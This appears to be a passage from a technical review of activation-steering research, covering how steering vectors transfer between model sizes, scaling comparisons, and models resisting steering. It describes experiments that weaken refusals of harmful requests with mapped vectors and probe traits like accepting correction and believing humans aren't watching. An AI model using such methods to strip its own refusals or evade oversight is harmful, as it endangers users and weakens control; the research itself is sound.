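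Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that a linear map exists between the activations of models that share a tokenizer and training data. They assume that these models learn the same features, such as "this text is French" or "this text is about dogs", and that each activation is a sum of feature vectors weighted by how active the features are. If each feature is equally active in both models, the models differ only in the direction they assign to each feature, and a matrix can translate one set of directions into the other. The translation can't be exact if the small model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, because some feature directions will then overlap.

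Bello and colleagues support this picture with sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They used a single matrix to predict the 2B model's 16,384 feature vectors from the 9B model's, and found a total error of about 114 (the square root of the summed squared errors), which they describe as small per entry. Feature vectors in such autoencoders normally have length 1, which would give the 2B vectors a total size of 128 on the same measure. A fit based on unrelated vectors would then leave an error of about 113. They report much larger errors for random matrices, but that comparison is fair only if the random vectors were equally short. Separately trained autoencoders also have their features in different orders, so even models with identical features could fail this test. The steering experiments are a better test of the hypothesis.

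### Why the offset drops out

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset should play no part in converting it. If the map converts h⁺ and h⁻ separately, the difference between the results is

(A h⁺ + p) − (A h⁻ + p) = A(h⁺ − h⁻) = Av

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this rule and then rescales the mapped vector to length 1, so that a given steering strength always adds a vector of the same size.

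Bello and colleagues map a steering vector v to the larger model as Av + p. They give no reason for adding p, and the formula seems to treat v as an ordinary activation. Adding p could change the direction of the mapped vector. Suppose A turns (x, y) into (x, y, x + y), and p is (0, 6, 0). A steering vector of (2, 0) should become (2, 0, 2), but with the offset it becomes (2, 6, 2). After rescaling to a fixed length, its component in the intended direction is only about 43% of that length. The vector for the opposite behaviour, (−2, 0), becomes (−2, 6, −2). The two mapped vectors should point in opposite directions, but their cosine similarity is 0.64. A steering vector of zero would also become a push along p.

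The harm depends on how long the offset p is compared with Av, which Bello and colleagues don't report. Their mapped vectors steered the larger model, so p was probably short relative to Av, or their software may have left it out.

Other objects need other rules. A probe is a vector that measures something, such as how French a text is, by taking its dot product with an activation. To use the small model's probe w on the large model, researchers need a map B in the reverse direction, from large to small:

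w · (B h_L + b) = (Bᵀw) · h_L + w · b

The converted probe is therefore Bᵀw, and the offset b only adds the same constant to every score. The removal formula from the first section uses a direction both to measure a component and to subtract it, so converting the formula would require both rules. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), published well before the hypothesis was named, steers GPT-2 Large with a matrix W that compares two vectors. Converting W with a linear map H gives HᵀWH, with one H for each vector. The paper applied the converted matrix to models from 124 million to 6 billion parameters.

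### From Gemma 2 2B to 9B

Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on ten million tokens, using general text for the base models and a mixture with one-third chat data for the instruction-tuned ones. Both maps connect layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 20 of the 9B model. The paper recommends choosing layers at a similar relative depth, but layer 20 is more than three-quarters of the way through the 2B model's 26 layers and only about halfway through the 9B model's 42.

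The most direct test was on refusal. The steering vector was the average activation on 128 harmless instructions minus the average on 128 harmful ones. Bello and colleagues added it to the 9B model at a range of strengths, and GPT-4.1 rated the replies to harmful requests as harmless or harmful. The vector mapped from the 2B model weakened refusals about as much as one computed on the 9B model, and they report that transfer in the other direction also worked. They plot averages over only 15 replies at each strength, so a moderate difference between the two vectors could easily go unnoticed. They also chose layers where steering already worked in both models.

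The second test used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on traits such as narcissism, openness and willingness to accept correction. The score for each question is the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer. Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model once with its own vector and once with the mapped one, then correlated the two sets of scores at each steering strength. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for preferring immediate rewards to 0.98 for believing that humans aren't watching.

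These correlations could be high even if the mapped vector had no effect. Suppose three questions have unsteered scores of −4, 0 and 4. If the 9B model's own vector adds 2 to each score and the mapped vector adds nothing, the scores are −2, 2, 6 and −4, 0, 4, which correlate perfectly. This failure would raise the mean squared error, which was low, at 0.005 to 0.096. But the error would also be low if both vectors had almost no effect. Bello and colleagues don't report how far either vector moved the scores, and they don't test a random vector sent through the same map.

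Their steering tests also cover only one pair of sizes, in base and instruction-tuned versions. They ask whether a 100-million-parameter model could steer a 70-billion-parameter one, but don't test it. They note that Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues, working at the same time, got mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear one.

### Building a direction from edited explanations

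*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tests a much larger jump in size and includes the missing controls. Vitenko aims to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models often check a result several times, starting a new paragraph with a word like "Wait" or "But".

The direction comes from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained on one layer of a language model. The first model describes an activation in words, and the second rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko trained such a pair for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, using about 900,000 text positions.

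He then took one correct solution to a competition problem and found 35 paragraph breaks after which the model started to doubt itself. At each break, the first model described the activation, ending with a prediction of the next words. In one case, the prediction was a question about a possible miscalculation. Vitenko replaced each prediction with a fixed sentence saying that the derivation would continue. The second model, R, turned both descriptions back into activations:

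δ(i) = R(edited description i) − R(original description i)

Scaling each difference to length 1, averaging the 35 results and scaling the average to length 1 gives the direction N. During generation, the software adds N at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens:

h' = h + α‖h‖N

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so α is the relative strength. On the 1.7B model, α is 1 (100%), five times the strength Raj used when he compared side effects. Such strong steering may not ruin the text because paragraph breaks make up only about 3–5% of tokens. When Vitenko reran steered solutions with and without the added vector, the token right after a break changed strongly, but 99.1% of the other tokens' probabilities changed by less than a fifth.

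With the steering direction N, the 1.7B model generated 45.8% fewer tokens on the full GSM8K test and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. A prompt asking for concise solutions reduced tokens by 34.9% with almost no loss. On the harder questions in that test, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while N left it about the same. Even before any transfer, the direction mainly saves more tokens than the prompt but loses some accuracy, so an operator should try the prompt first.

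### The same direction in models up to 235B

Vitenko used ridge regression to fit maps from Qwen3-1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models, with about 46,700 positions in web and reasoning text for each pair. He chose layers about 70% of the way through each model, converted N using only the matrix, and rescaled the result to length 1. The 30B and 235B models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, about 22 billion in the 235B model.

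The table covers two tests, one with 400 questions from MATH, ranging from easy to hard, and one with 128 competition problems. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Strength α | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy | Competitions: tokens saved | Competitions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | 90.2% (−2.1) | 14.1% | 50.0% (−7.0) |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | 97.8% (−0.1) | 11.1% | 72.7% (−3.2) |
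| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | 99.0% (−0.6) | 11.6% | 76.6% (−5.4) |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | 99.2% (−0.8) | 22.5% | 83.4% (−5.6) |

The accuracies are for the unsteered models, with the change from steering in brackets. On MATH, the mapped direction saved at least as many tokens in the larger models as N did in the model N came from. It also removed 88–92% of the paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt.

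The similar savings partly reflect how Vitenko chose the strengths. For each model, he ruled out strengths that reduced accuracy by more than 1 point on separate development questions or more than doubled the share of answers that hit the length limit. From the rest, he picked the strength whose saving came closest to the small model's 48.8% on those questions. The table therefore shows that each larger model has a strength at which the direction works about as well, but not that the models respond equally to the same strength. The strength selected for the 235B model is twice the 8B model's. A modest increase can be harmful, since 39% of the 235B model's answers hit the length limit at a strength of 2.

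Several controls support the claim that the direction itself transferred. Random directions from the 1.7B model, sent through the same maps, made answers 3.5–7.2% longer. Vitenko also built difference-of-means vectors by subtracting activations before "Wait" paragraphs from activations before ordinary ones. On the 8B model, the vector built on that model saved 26.7% of tokens, while the one mapped from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%, or about four-fifths as much. This comparison is the study's closest measure of how much of the effect is lost in mapping. The mapped N saved 31.9%, so how Vitenko found the direction seems to have mattered more than which model he found it in.

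N has no equally independent check, because that would require training a new autoencoder on the larger model. Vitenko built a version of N from the larger models' own moments of doubt, but he used the maps and the 1.7B autoencoder to read them. The resulting direction was nearly the same as the mapped N, with cosine similarities of 0.95–0.96.

### What the direction removes on hard problems

The larger models answer nearly all the MATH questions correctly, so we can't use those questions to tell whether steering preserves the models' ability. The 235B model's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but that doubled its error rate from 0.8% to 1.6%. On competition problems, which leave more room for a loss, all four models lost between 3 and 7 points. Only the 8B model clearly lost less than the 1.7B model, and the differences for the 30B and 235B models could be due to chance.

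Every other shortening method that Vitenko tried on these problems also had a lower accuracy estimate than the unsteered model, so the accuracy loss isn't specific to steering or to the maps. On the 8B model, blocking words such as "Wait" at the start of paragraphs reduced token use by 13.1% and accuracy by 2.6 points. Both figures are slightly better than those for the mapped direction, although the gap may be noise.

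The loss probably occurs because N discourages all checks, including those that find mistakes. In the solution Vitenko used to build N, one of the suppressed doubts was justified, because the model had calculated an area as 624 when the problem gave it as 288. On the 1.7B model, steering did not lower the score on the easiest of the five MATH difficulty levels but lowered it by 8.2 points on the hardest, which would make sense if hard problems need more of their checks. Vitenko notes that other effects of steering could produce the same pattern.

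He measured how often checks help by interrupting the unsteered 1.7B model before and after each of 43,539 checks and asking for its current answer. Only 1.8% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 41%, the answer was right both times, and in most of the others it was wrong both times. This measure is imperfect because a check that leaves the answer unchanged may still prevent a later error.

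Two attempts to steer only at the redundant checks failed. A direction built only from redundant doubt was almost identical to one built from useful doubt. A probe could partly predict when a useful check was about to start, so Vitenko switched off the steering at those points. This worked no better than switching it off equally often at random points. Accuracy was 1 point lower, within the margin of error, and the saving fell from 29.5% to 20.1%. When the probe switched the steering off, the model tended to start a run of checks, most of them redundant.

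### A direction transfers better than a tool for reading activations

The 1.7B autoencoder might also be able to describe a larger model's activations, which would save researchers from training a new autoencoder for each model size. Vitenko tested this on the 8B and 30B models using two maps. The first converts the larger model's activations for the 1.7B autoencoder to describe, and the second converts the rebuilt activations back.

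He scored the result by how much of the variation between activations it reproduced, after scaling them all to length 1. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy whose error is as large as the variation scores 0.

| What produced the estimate | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model's activation, through both maps and the written description | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Larger model's activation, through both maps only | 0.58 | 0.69 |
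| Small model's activation on the same text, through one map | 0.44 | 0.50 |

On its own model, the autoencoder scored 0.63, so most of the loss comes from putting the activation into words, though the maps also lose a good deal. A useful description should also reveal how the larger model differs from the small one. Vitenko tested this at paragraph breaks where one model was more likely than the other to start expressing doubt. The descriptions reflected that difference only weakly, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. The mapped activations, without the text step, gave correlations of 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model. The descriptions mostly capture what both models have read and little of what the larger model will do next.

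The last row of the table also directly tests the transferability hypothesis. An affine map from the small model's activations predicts only about half of the variation in the larger model's. A nonlinear network did hardly better, at 0.47 and 0.51, so the affine map's linearity doesn't fully explain the missing half. Some of it may be information that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks. Steering can still work despite this loss because the map needs to get only one direction roughly right, whereas a reading tool depends on most of the activation. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that two models represent everything in the same way.

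Fitting the map also requires running the large model on tens of thousands of positions, or on millions of tokens in Bello and colleagues' case. An ordinary contrastive vector takes a few hundred pairs of examples, so computing it directly on the large model is usually easier. Mapping makes more sense when the small model has something that would take a lot of compute to reproduce, such as a trained autoencoder, or when one map can carry many directions.

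### Vectors moved without a fitted map

Models of the same width can exchange vectors without a map, and such swaps show how similar two models must be for a vector to transfer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors at every layer to improve mathematical reasoning, then swapped them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of a model. Across 14 swaps, the gain ranged from −0.34 to 0.94 of what the receiving model got from its own vectors, with a median of about 0.34.

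| Model | From | To | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Base | Instruction-tuned | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instruction-tuned | Base | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | Instruction-tuned | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | Instruction-tuned | −0.34 |

Steering vectors from base models worked fairly well in instruction-tuned models, as Panickssery and colleagues had found with Llama 2. But sharing a common ancestor did not guarantee transfer, and one swap made the receiving model worse. Trained vectors like these may be harder to transfer than vectors averaged over contrasting examples, because training can fit them closely to one network. Sinii and colleagues did not test transfer between model sizes.

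The study also suggests that a direction that works at one layer may be of little use at another. Adding a vector at an early layer changed later layers in a direction nearly at right angles to the vectors trained for those layers, even though vectors at many depths improved accuracy by similar amounts.

In *Can Abstract Concepts from LLM Improve SLM Performance?*, Tandon (2025) took vectors from three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and added them to seven models with 0.6 to 9 billion. He matched layers only by number, so a vector from layer 10 went into layer 10 regardless of each model's depth. He fitted no map between the models' activations, and he doesn't explain how a vector from Phi-4, with 5,120 entries, can be added to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, which have 1,024.

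Tandon's results don't support his claim of consistent improvements. Scores rose in 36 of the 63 combinations of source, target and benchmark, fell in 24 and stayed the same in 3. The change was less than 1 percentage point in 51 of them. Unsteered scores varied far more than this between runs. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored anywhere from 10.7% to 19.9% on MATH. Tandon attributes this variation mostly to using different machines. He also found almost no correlation between the directions from Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, which gives little reason to expect a raw vector to transfer. A fitted map might still work, because two models can store the same concept along unrelated directions.

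Subliminal learning provides less direct evidence. In these experiments, a model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on the numbers starts to prefer cats too. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain this by showing that the instruction acts largely like a steering vector and that the second model learns a similar vector. The effect appears mainly when both models start from the same weights. In a more overt version of the same process, Vitenko fine-tuned an 8B model on solutions from its steered copy, and the model then used 33.2% fewer tokens without steering.

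To see why the hidden preference doesn't pass between different models, Blank and colleagues computed vectors for ten traits in both Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B. They tested whether steering one model with its own cat vector, for example, made it better at predicting what the other had written under the cat instruction. Steering helped most reliably on text from the same model. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences and didn't help it predict Qwen's ordinary text. Blank and colleagues conclude that some of a steering vector's effects follow from its meaning and others are specific to one model.

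If so, a map might preserve a vector's intended effect but change its side effects, and the larger model would need its own capability and safety tests. But the comparison used two model families of about the same size, so it doesn't show that traits fail to pass between sizes of one family. Subliminal learning also changes the student's weights, and Blank and colleagues did not send any vector through a fitted map.

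## Rebuilding the same steering method at each model size

Researchers can avoid mapping a steering vector between models by rebuilding it on each one. Results differ on whether rebuilt vectors work better or worse in larger models, partly because "steerable" has two meanings.

Suppose steering raises a small model's score for some behaviour by 10 points for every 10% of relative strength (the added vector's length as a percentage of the activation's), but its text becomes incoherent above 20%. A large model gains only 5 points per 10% but stays coherent up to 60%. The small model is more sensitive, but the large one can gain more before its text breaks down, 30 points instead of 20. The small model would therefore look more steerable if both were tested at the same mild strength, but the large one would if each were pushed to its limit.

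### Conflicting results

In July 2025, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* reported weaker effects in larger models. Another 2025 study, published in *Science* in February 2026, tested 512 concepts and found that newer, larger models were more steerable. MIT News lists Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and Daniel Beaglehole among its authors. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, describes an experiment in which larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer the author was steering them towards.

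| | Llama 2 study | 512-concept study | Forum experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 Chat 7B, 13B and 70B | Language models of several sizes | Gemma 3 in several sizes |
| Behaviour | Refusing harmful requests | Fears, love of a place, personas, expertise and moods | Calling a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl |
| Measure | Change in how often the model picks the refusal from two options | Share of concepts that steered replies express | Share of replies containing "owl" |
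| Strength | One value for all sizes | Tuned | A range of values, with five coding questions to check for damage |
| Result in larger models | Weaker effect | More concepts steered | Incoherence before the wrong answer |

Comparisons within a single model family are inconclusive. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) rebuilt vectors on five sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each vector was meant to make the model complete a prompt with a particular word. The average gain in that word's probability rose from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, levelling off after 2.8 billion parameters.

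*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found the reverse in OLMo, another open family. It scored whole replies on success, coherence and diversity combined. The 7B model did clearly better in 8 of 16 combinations of dataset and method, and the 32B model did in only 2. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Soo and colleagues found that effectiveness varies nonlinearly with model size.

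### Three parameters for three models

The Llama 2 study summarises its results with a curve. If x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the largest effect at any layer,

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Nearly all of the drop occurs between 7B and 13B, even though the 70B model is about five times the size of the 13B model.

The curve has three adjustable numbers, and the study has three models. Such a curve can pass exactly through any three points that fall quickly and then more slowly, so a good fit was guaranteed and is not evidence that the relationship is exponential. A sudden drop somewhere between 7B and 13B would fit just as well. Testing the shape would take at least a fourth model. The curve also fails for models below about 2.3 billion parameters, where it predicts that a probability changes by more than 1, which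 is impossible.

The fall between 7B and 13B may still be real. The researchers suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. However, they scaled each vector to the average length of the contrasting differences without relating it to the length of the activations, so the vector may simply have been smaller relative to the activations in the larger models.

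The same steering push could also have quite different measured effects in two models if they refuse at different rates before steering. At every size, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it. The Llama 2 researchers attribute this to safety training, which has already moved chat models close to maximum refusal. Adding 1 to the refusal option's logit raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%.

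### Steering Gemma 3 towards a false fact

The forum experiment tests how far each model can be steered before it breaks. Its author had Claude build a vector from a single pair of sentences, one calling the caracara an owl and the other a hawk. The author then looked for strengths at which the model answered "owl" but could still solve the coding questions. The range of such strengths was narrower in larger models, and no strength worked in the largest.

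The evidence for that last result is weak. There were only five coding questions, so one extra failure lowers the score by 20 percentage points. The vector also came from a single pair, and Panickssery and colleagues found that such vectors work inconsistently. This pair contrasts two wrong answers, so the vector pushes towards "owl" and away from "hawk" but doesn't directly oppose "falcon", the answer the model would otherwise give. For two other questions, about a capital city and a planet, the author contrasted the wrong answer with the right one, but tried these only on the three smaller models. The usable range also narrowed with size in those tests.

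The author thinks larger models may recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make a known fact harder to override. Larger models may also correct themselves while being steered. But the author acknowledges that steering toward a false fact is unusually demanding, and the result may not apply to tone or willingness to refuse. In the comments, a reader developing a different steering method reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

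### How the vector is built

Larger models appear more steerable, but they also tend to be newer, so better training could explain some of the improvement. The number of steerable concepts also depends heavily on how researchers extract the vectors.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) studied the same 512 concepts again in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. To build a vector for a fear of marriage, for example, they compared prompts that told the model to play someone with that fear to prompts that didn't. Every prompt ended with the same few formatting tokens, and the original study took its activations from one of them. The table shows how often steering succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B when only the choice of token changed.

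| Source of the activations | Fears | Moods | Average of five concept types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token used in the original study | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Best other fixed token | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| Worst other fixed token | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Token chosen separately for each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The last method picks the token that attends most to the instruction about the concept. When Davarmanesh and colleagues also used that attention as a training target for the vector, success rose above 90%. Steering thus went from working for half of the concepts to working for nearly all of them, with no change in model size. A large difference between two model sizes could therefore arise because a fixed token suits one of them better.

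The right layers to steer can also differ between sizes. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention to the instruction was highest in roughly layers 5 to 20 of 32. In Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest layers were mostly in the first half of the network, with a second group near the end for some types of concept. In Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, the strongest layers were towards the end. Comparing models by steering each at the same relative depth may therefore not be fair.

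Billa shows that a steerable model can look unsteerable if the vector is applied at the wrong layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a vector for "Paris" had no effect on prompts whose answer was "London" when applied at the middle layer, but at layer 22 of 26 it changed the answer to "Paris". In the Llama 2 study, steering refusal had the largest effects about 40% of the way through the network. The best layer seems to depend on both the behaviour and the model.

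Small models could still help researchers decide which concepts are worth trying on a large one. Billa applies the model's output matrix to unsteered activations at each layer and counts how often the right next word ranks first. The best layer's score on Qwen2.5 1.5B predicted how well steering would work on Llama 3.1 8B for the same concepts, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The score is close to zero on prompts the model answers wrongly, so the growth in Pythia may partly reflect larger models knowing more of the answers.

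### How a false trend can arise

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an audit from August 2026, shows how such choices can together create a trend. It covers 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each concept, such as Paris or Einstein, the researchers averaged the model's activations on a few sentences about it and subtracted the average on neutral sentences. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations on prompts such as "My favourite...is".

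The first, simple procedure used the same raw multiplier and layer in every model and measured the probability of the concept's first token. In Qwen3, the measured effect rose steadily from 0.6B to 14B. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, so steering was more than twice as strong in some models as in others, relative to their activations. These percentages didn't rise steadily with size, and in another set of models the same procedure could produce a false decline in the effect.

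To see how the errors multiply, suppose two models respond identically, with the target word's logit rising by 1 for every 10% of relative strength at each model's best layer.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative strength from the same raw multiplier | 12% | 27% |
| Share of the effect left at the fixed layer | 50% | 80% |
| Gain in the word's logit | 0.6 | 2.16 |
| Probability before steering | 1% | 5% |
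| Probability after steering | 1.8% | 31.3% |

The large model gains about 26 percentage points and the small one 0.8, although the two are equally steerable. The unequal push and the fixed layer make the logit gains differ by a factor of 3.6, and the different starting probabilities make the percentage-point gains differ by a factor of more than 30.

### What the audit corrected

The researchers changed all three parts of the procedure. They used relative instead of raw strength, and they chose the layer and strength on some of the 24 concepts before scoring the others. They also replaced the first-token probability with a contrast:

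effect = change in [log P(target words) − log P(control words)]

For Paris, the target words include "Paris" and "Eiffel", and the control words relate to Tokyo. A vector that only makes the model mention cities raises the scores of both sets, so the contrast between them changes little. A concept passed if its own vector raised this contrast, the control's vector reversed it and random vectors did neither.

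With settings chosen on other concepts, the pass rates of five Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. With a fixed layer and strength, they were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, a much larger drop after the second model. The two series aren't directly comparable, because the fixed-setting rates probably come from the initial set of eight concepts. Those rates are all multiples of one-eighth, and a single concept in a set of eight changes the rate by 12.5 points.

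The audit concludes that correcting any one of the three choices removes the false growth, but its test of the separate causes only partly supports this. The researchers compared raw with relative strength and fixed with held-out settings, but used the corrected measure in all four combinations, so they didn't test whether relative strength alone would have removed the trend in first-token probability.

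None of the four combinations of strength and layer settings showed a clear trend with model size. With raw strength and a fixed layer, the slope was +0.22 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.02 to +0.62). With both corrected, it was +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05). Correction didn't shrink the estimate but made its interval much wider, so this test mainly shows how uncertain the trend is.

### The corrected slope in Qwen3

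The main analysis used more prompts per concept and gave the same slope of +0.31, with a narrower interval of −0.11 to +0.73. The average effects behind it vary a great deal:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

Model size doubles about 4.5 times from 0.6B to 14B, so the slope implies a total rise of 1.4, with an interval from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. The result is compatible with either no growth or moderate growth. The audit's researchers estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

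Even this interval is probably too narrow for a claim about size in general. It comes from resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only five models. Each Qwen3 size is a separate training run, and differences in data or training could affect steering. The drop from 17.2 to 6.9 between neighbouring sizes is far larger than the whole estimated trend. An ordinary regression on the five averages, which treats such differences as random, gives a slope of 0.30 with a 95% interval of −3.7 to +4.3, which includes both a steep rise and a steep fall.

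An operator may also not notice a large effect on this measure. An effect of 6.9 means the target words became about 1,000 times more likely relative to the control words, but if a word's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still almost never write it.

Steering that has a large effect can also produce useless text. In one audit example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a fluent story set in Paris at a relative strength of 20%, but at 35% it only repeated "Parisian", "Paris" and "France". The search for the best setting in Qwen3 covered strengths from 25% to 400% and chose the setting with the largest effect on word probabilities, with no limit on how much ability the model could lose. Other models may tolerate stronger steering than Llama, but most of this range was well above the 35% at which Llama only repeated words.

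The search also selected the deepest layer option available for every Qwen3 model, about 80% of the way through. Vectors added this late can directly raise the probability of related words, much as Jumle's stored facts made the model repeat "Pepper". The search might have selected a different layer if the researchers had scored complete replies.

### Effects from 24B to 72B

The five largest models in the audit all had clearly positive effects. The last column gives a smaller model from the same developer for comparison.

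| Model | Effect | 95% interval | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 4.5 to 6.4 | Ministral 8B: 7.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.9 | 18.5 to 27.1 | Gemma 2 9B: 21.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.9 | 2.7 to 7.2 | Qwen3 14B: 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5 | 3.0 to 6.1 | Llama 3.1 8B: 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.1 | 6.0 to 8.3 | – |

Three of the four pairs seem to show a decline, but the researchers searched fewer settings on the larger models. They tried only two layers and three strengths (50%, 100% and 200%), so they would have missed the best setting if a large model responded best at 25%. They also compressed the larger models' weights to save memory, though in a check on Qwen3 32B the effects were similar with and without compression (4.9 and 4.3).

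The positive effects are good evidence that rebuilt vectors still influence word probabilities at 70B and above. They are less informative about practical use, because even the weakest push in this search was stronger than the one that made the 8B Llama model repeat itself. Sprejer and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3 70B are more relevant to practical use, since they scored written answers and found a sizeable change in behaviour along with a 12-point loss of accuracy.

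### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison would use the same contrasting examples for every model and search the same range of relative strengths. It would also try several tokens and layers in each model, because a choice tuned on the small model may not suit the large one. Researchers would choose the settings on one set of questions and measure the effect on another, as Raj did.

Steering every model at the same relative strength is useful for comparing their sensitivity, but it may not disturb them equally. To compare how far each model can be steered, researchers should find the strongest effect that keeps capability loss within the same limit, such as 3 percentage points. The limit has to cover long written answers as well as multiple-choice tests, since performance on written mathematics fell far more under Raj's settings than his limit allowed.

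Researchers should also measure the behaviour in complete replies and report the steered score alongside the unsteered one. If one model already refuses 95% of harmful requests and another refuses 50%, a gain of 5 points is the most the first can show but only a tenth of what the second could. Steering both towards and away from the behaviour would help to show whether a small change comes from a weak vector or from a model with little room to change.

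Several families are necessary because one series can't separate size from the accidents of its training runs. A simple analysis would fit

effect = a(f) + b × log₂(size)

where a(f) is a separate starting level for each family f and b is the shared change per doubling. If other families varied as much as Qwen3 did in the audit, four series of five models would narrow the interval for b from about ±4.0 to ±1.3. Reaching ±0.3 would take nearly 70 such series, so adding more models of the usual kind is not practical.

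Reducing the variation between models would take fewer resources. Pythia's developers trained all its sizes on the same data in the same order, which removes one important difference. A small series of models with several training runs at each size would also let researchers measure how much steering varies between models of the same size.

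## How large models correct themselves while being steered

The write-up of the Gemma 3 experiment suggested that larger models may correct themselves while being steered. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though with a stray reference to a law of optics. The steering stayed on throughout.

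### How the study counts a correction

The study uses 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. For each response, McKenzie and colleagues pick a sparse-autoencoder feature at random and add its direction to the residual stream at one layer, for every generated token. To keep the direction off topic, they exclude the 100 features most active in unsteered answers to the same question. They also exclude abstract features where labels are available, because drift towards a concrete subject is easier to recognise. They tune the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts score about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers.

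Claude 4.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, acts as the judge. It divides a response into attempts only where the text explicitly starts over, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". It scores each attempt from 0 to 100 on how well it answers the question and avoids the steered topic. The two attempts in the probability example scored 0 and 75. A response counts as a successful correction if its last attempt scores even slightly higher than its first.

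When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its score in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. Four other judge models also found the most corrections in Llama 3.3 70B.

About half of the 70B model's restarts led to a higher score. This rate alone doesn't show that restarting helps on average, because if both attempts were equally poor and their scores varied randomly, the second would still score higher up to half the time.

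Self-correction doesn't seem to depend on using steering vectors from sparse autoencoders. McKenzie and colleagues also built vectors from the activations for random Wikipedia article titles, subtracting the average activation. With these, Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself in only about ten of 278 responses (3.6%, 95% interval 2.0% to 6.5%), but this still makes it unlikely that the behaviour is specific to one kind of vector.

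### Size, family and steering depth

Of the five models, only Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself at a substantial rate. It is larger than the others, but it also comes from a different release than Llama 3.1 8B, and the Gemma models have a different architecture and training. McKenzie and colleagues therefore say that they cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

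They also steered the models at different depths. Steering the 70B model at layer 33 of 80 left 47 later layers to process the disturbance, compared with 13 in the 8B model and 24 in Gemma 2 27B. They chose layer 33 because corrections were clearer there than at layer 50, where the sparse autoencoder had been trained, and they suggest that earlier steering leaves more room for correction. Part of the gap between models could therefore come from steering depth.

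The smaller models may also recover without saying so, which the judge would miss. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge meant to detect gradual returns to the topic, but left it out of their results because it was unreliable. A human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to the responses it had rated 8 or higher. In any case, explicit corrections are too rare to explain much of the difference in steerability between small and large models.

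The rate also depends on steering strength. When the researchers used the same strength for every feature instead of tuning it for each one, restarts (2.7%) and successful corrections (1.0%) peaked slightly below the usual strength. With about 226 responses at each level, those peaks represent roughly six restarts and two corrections, so their exact position is uncertain.

### Reading the text already written

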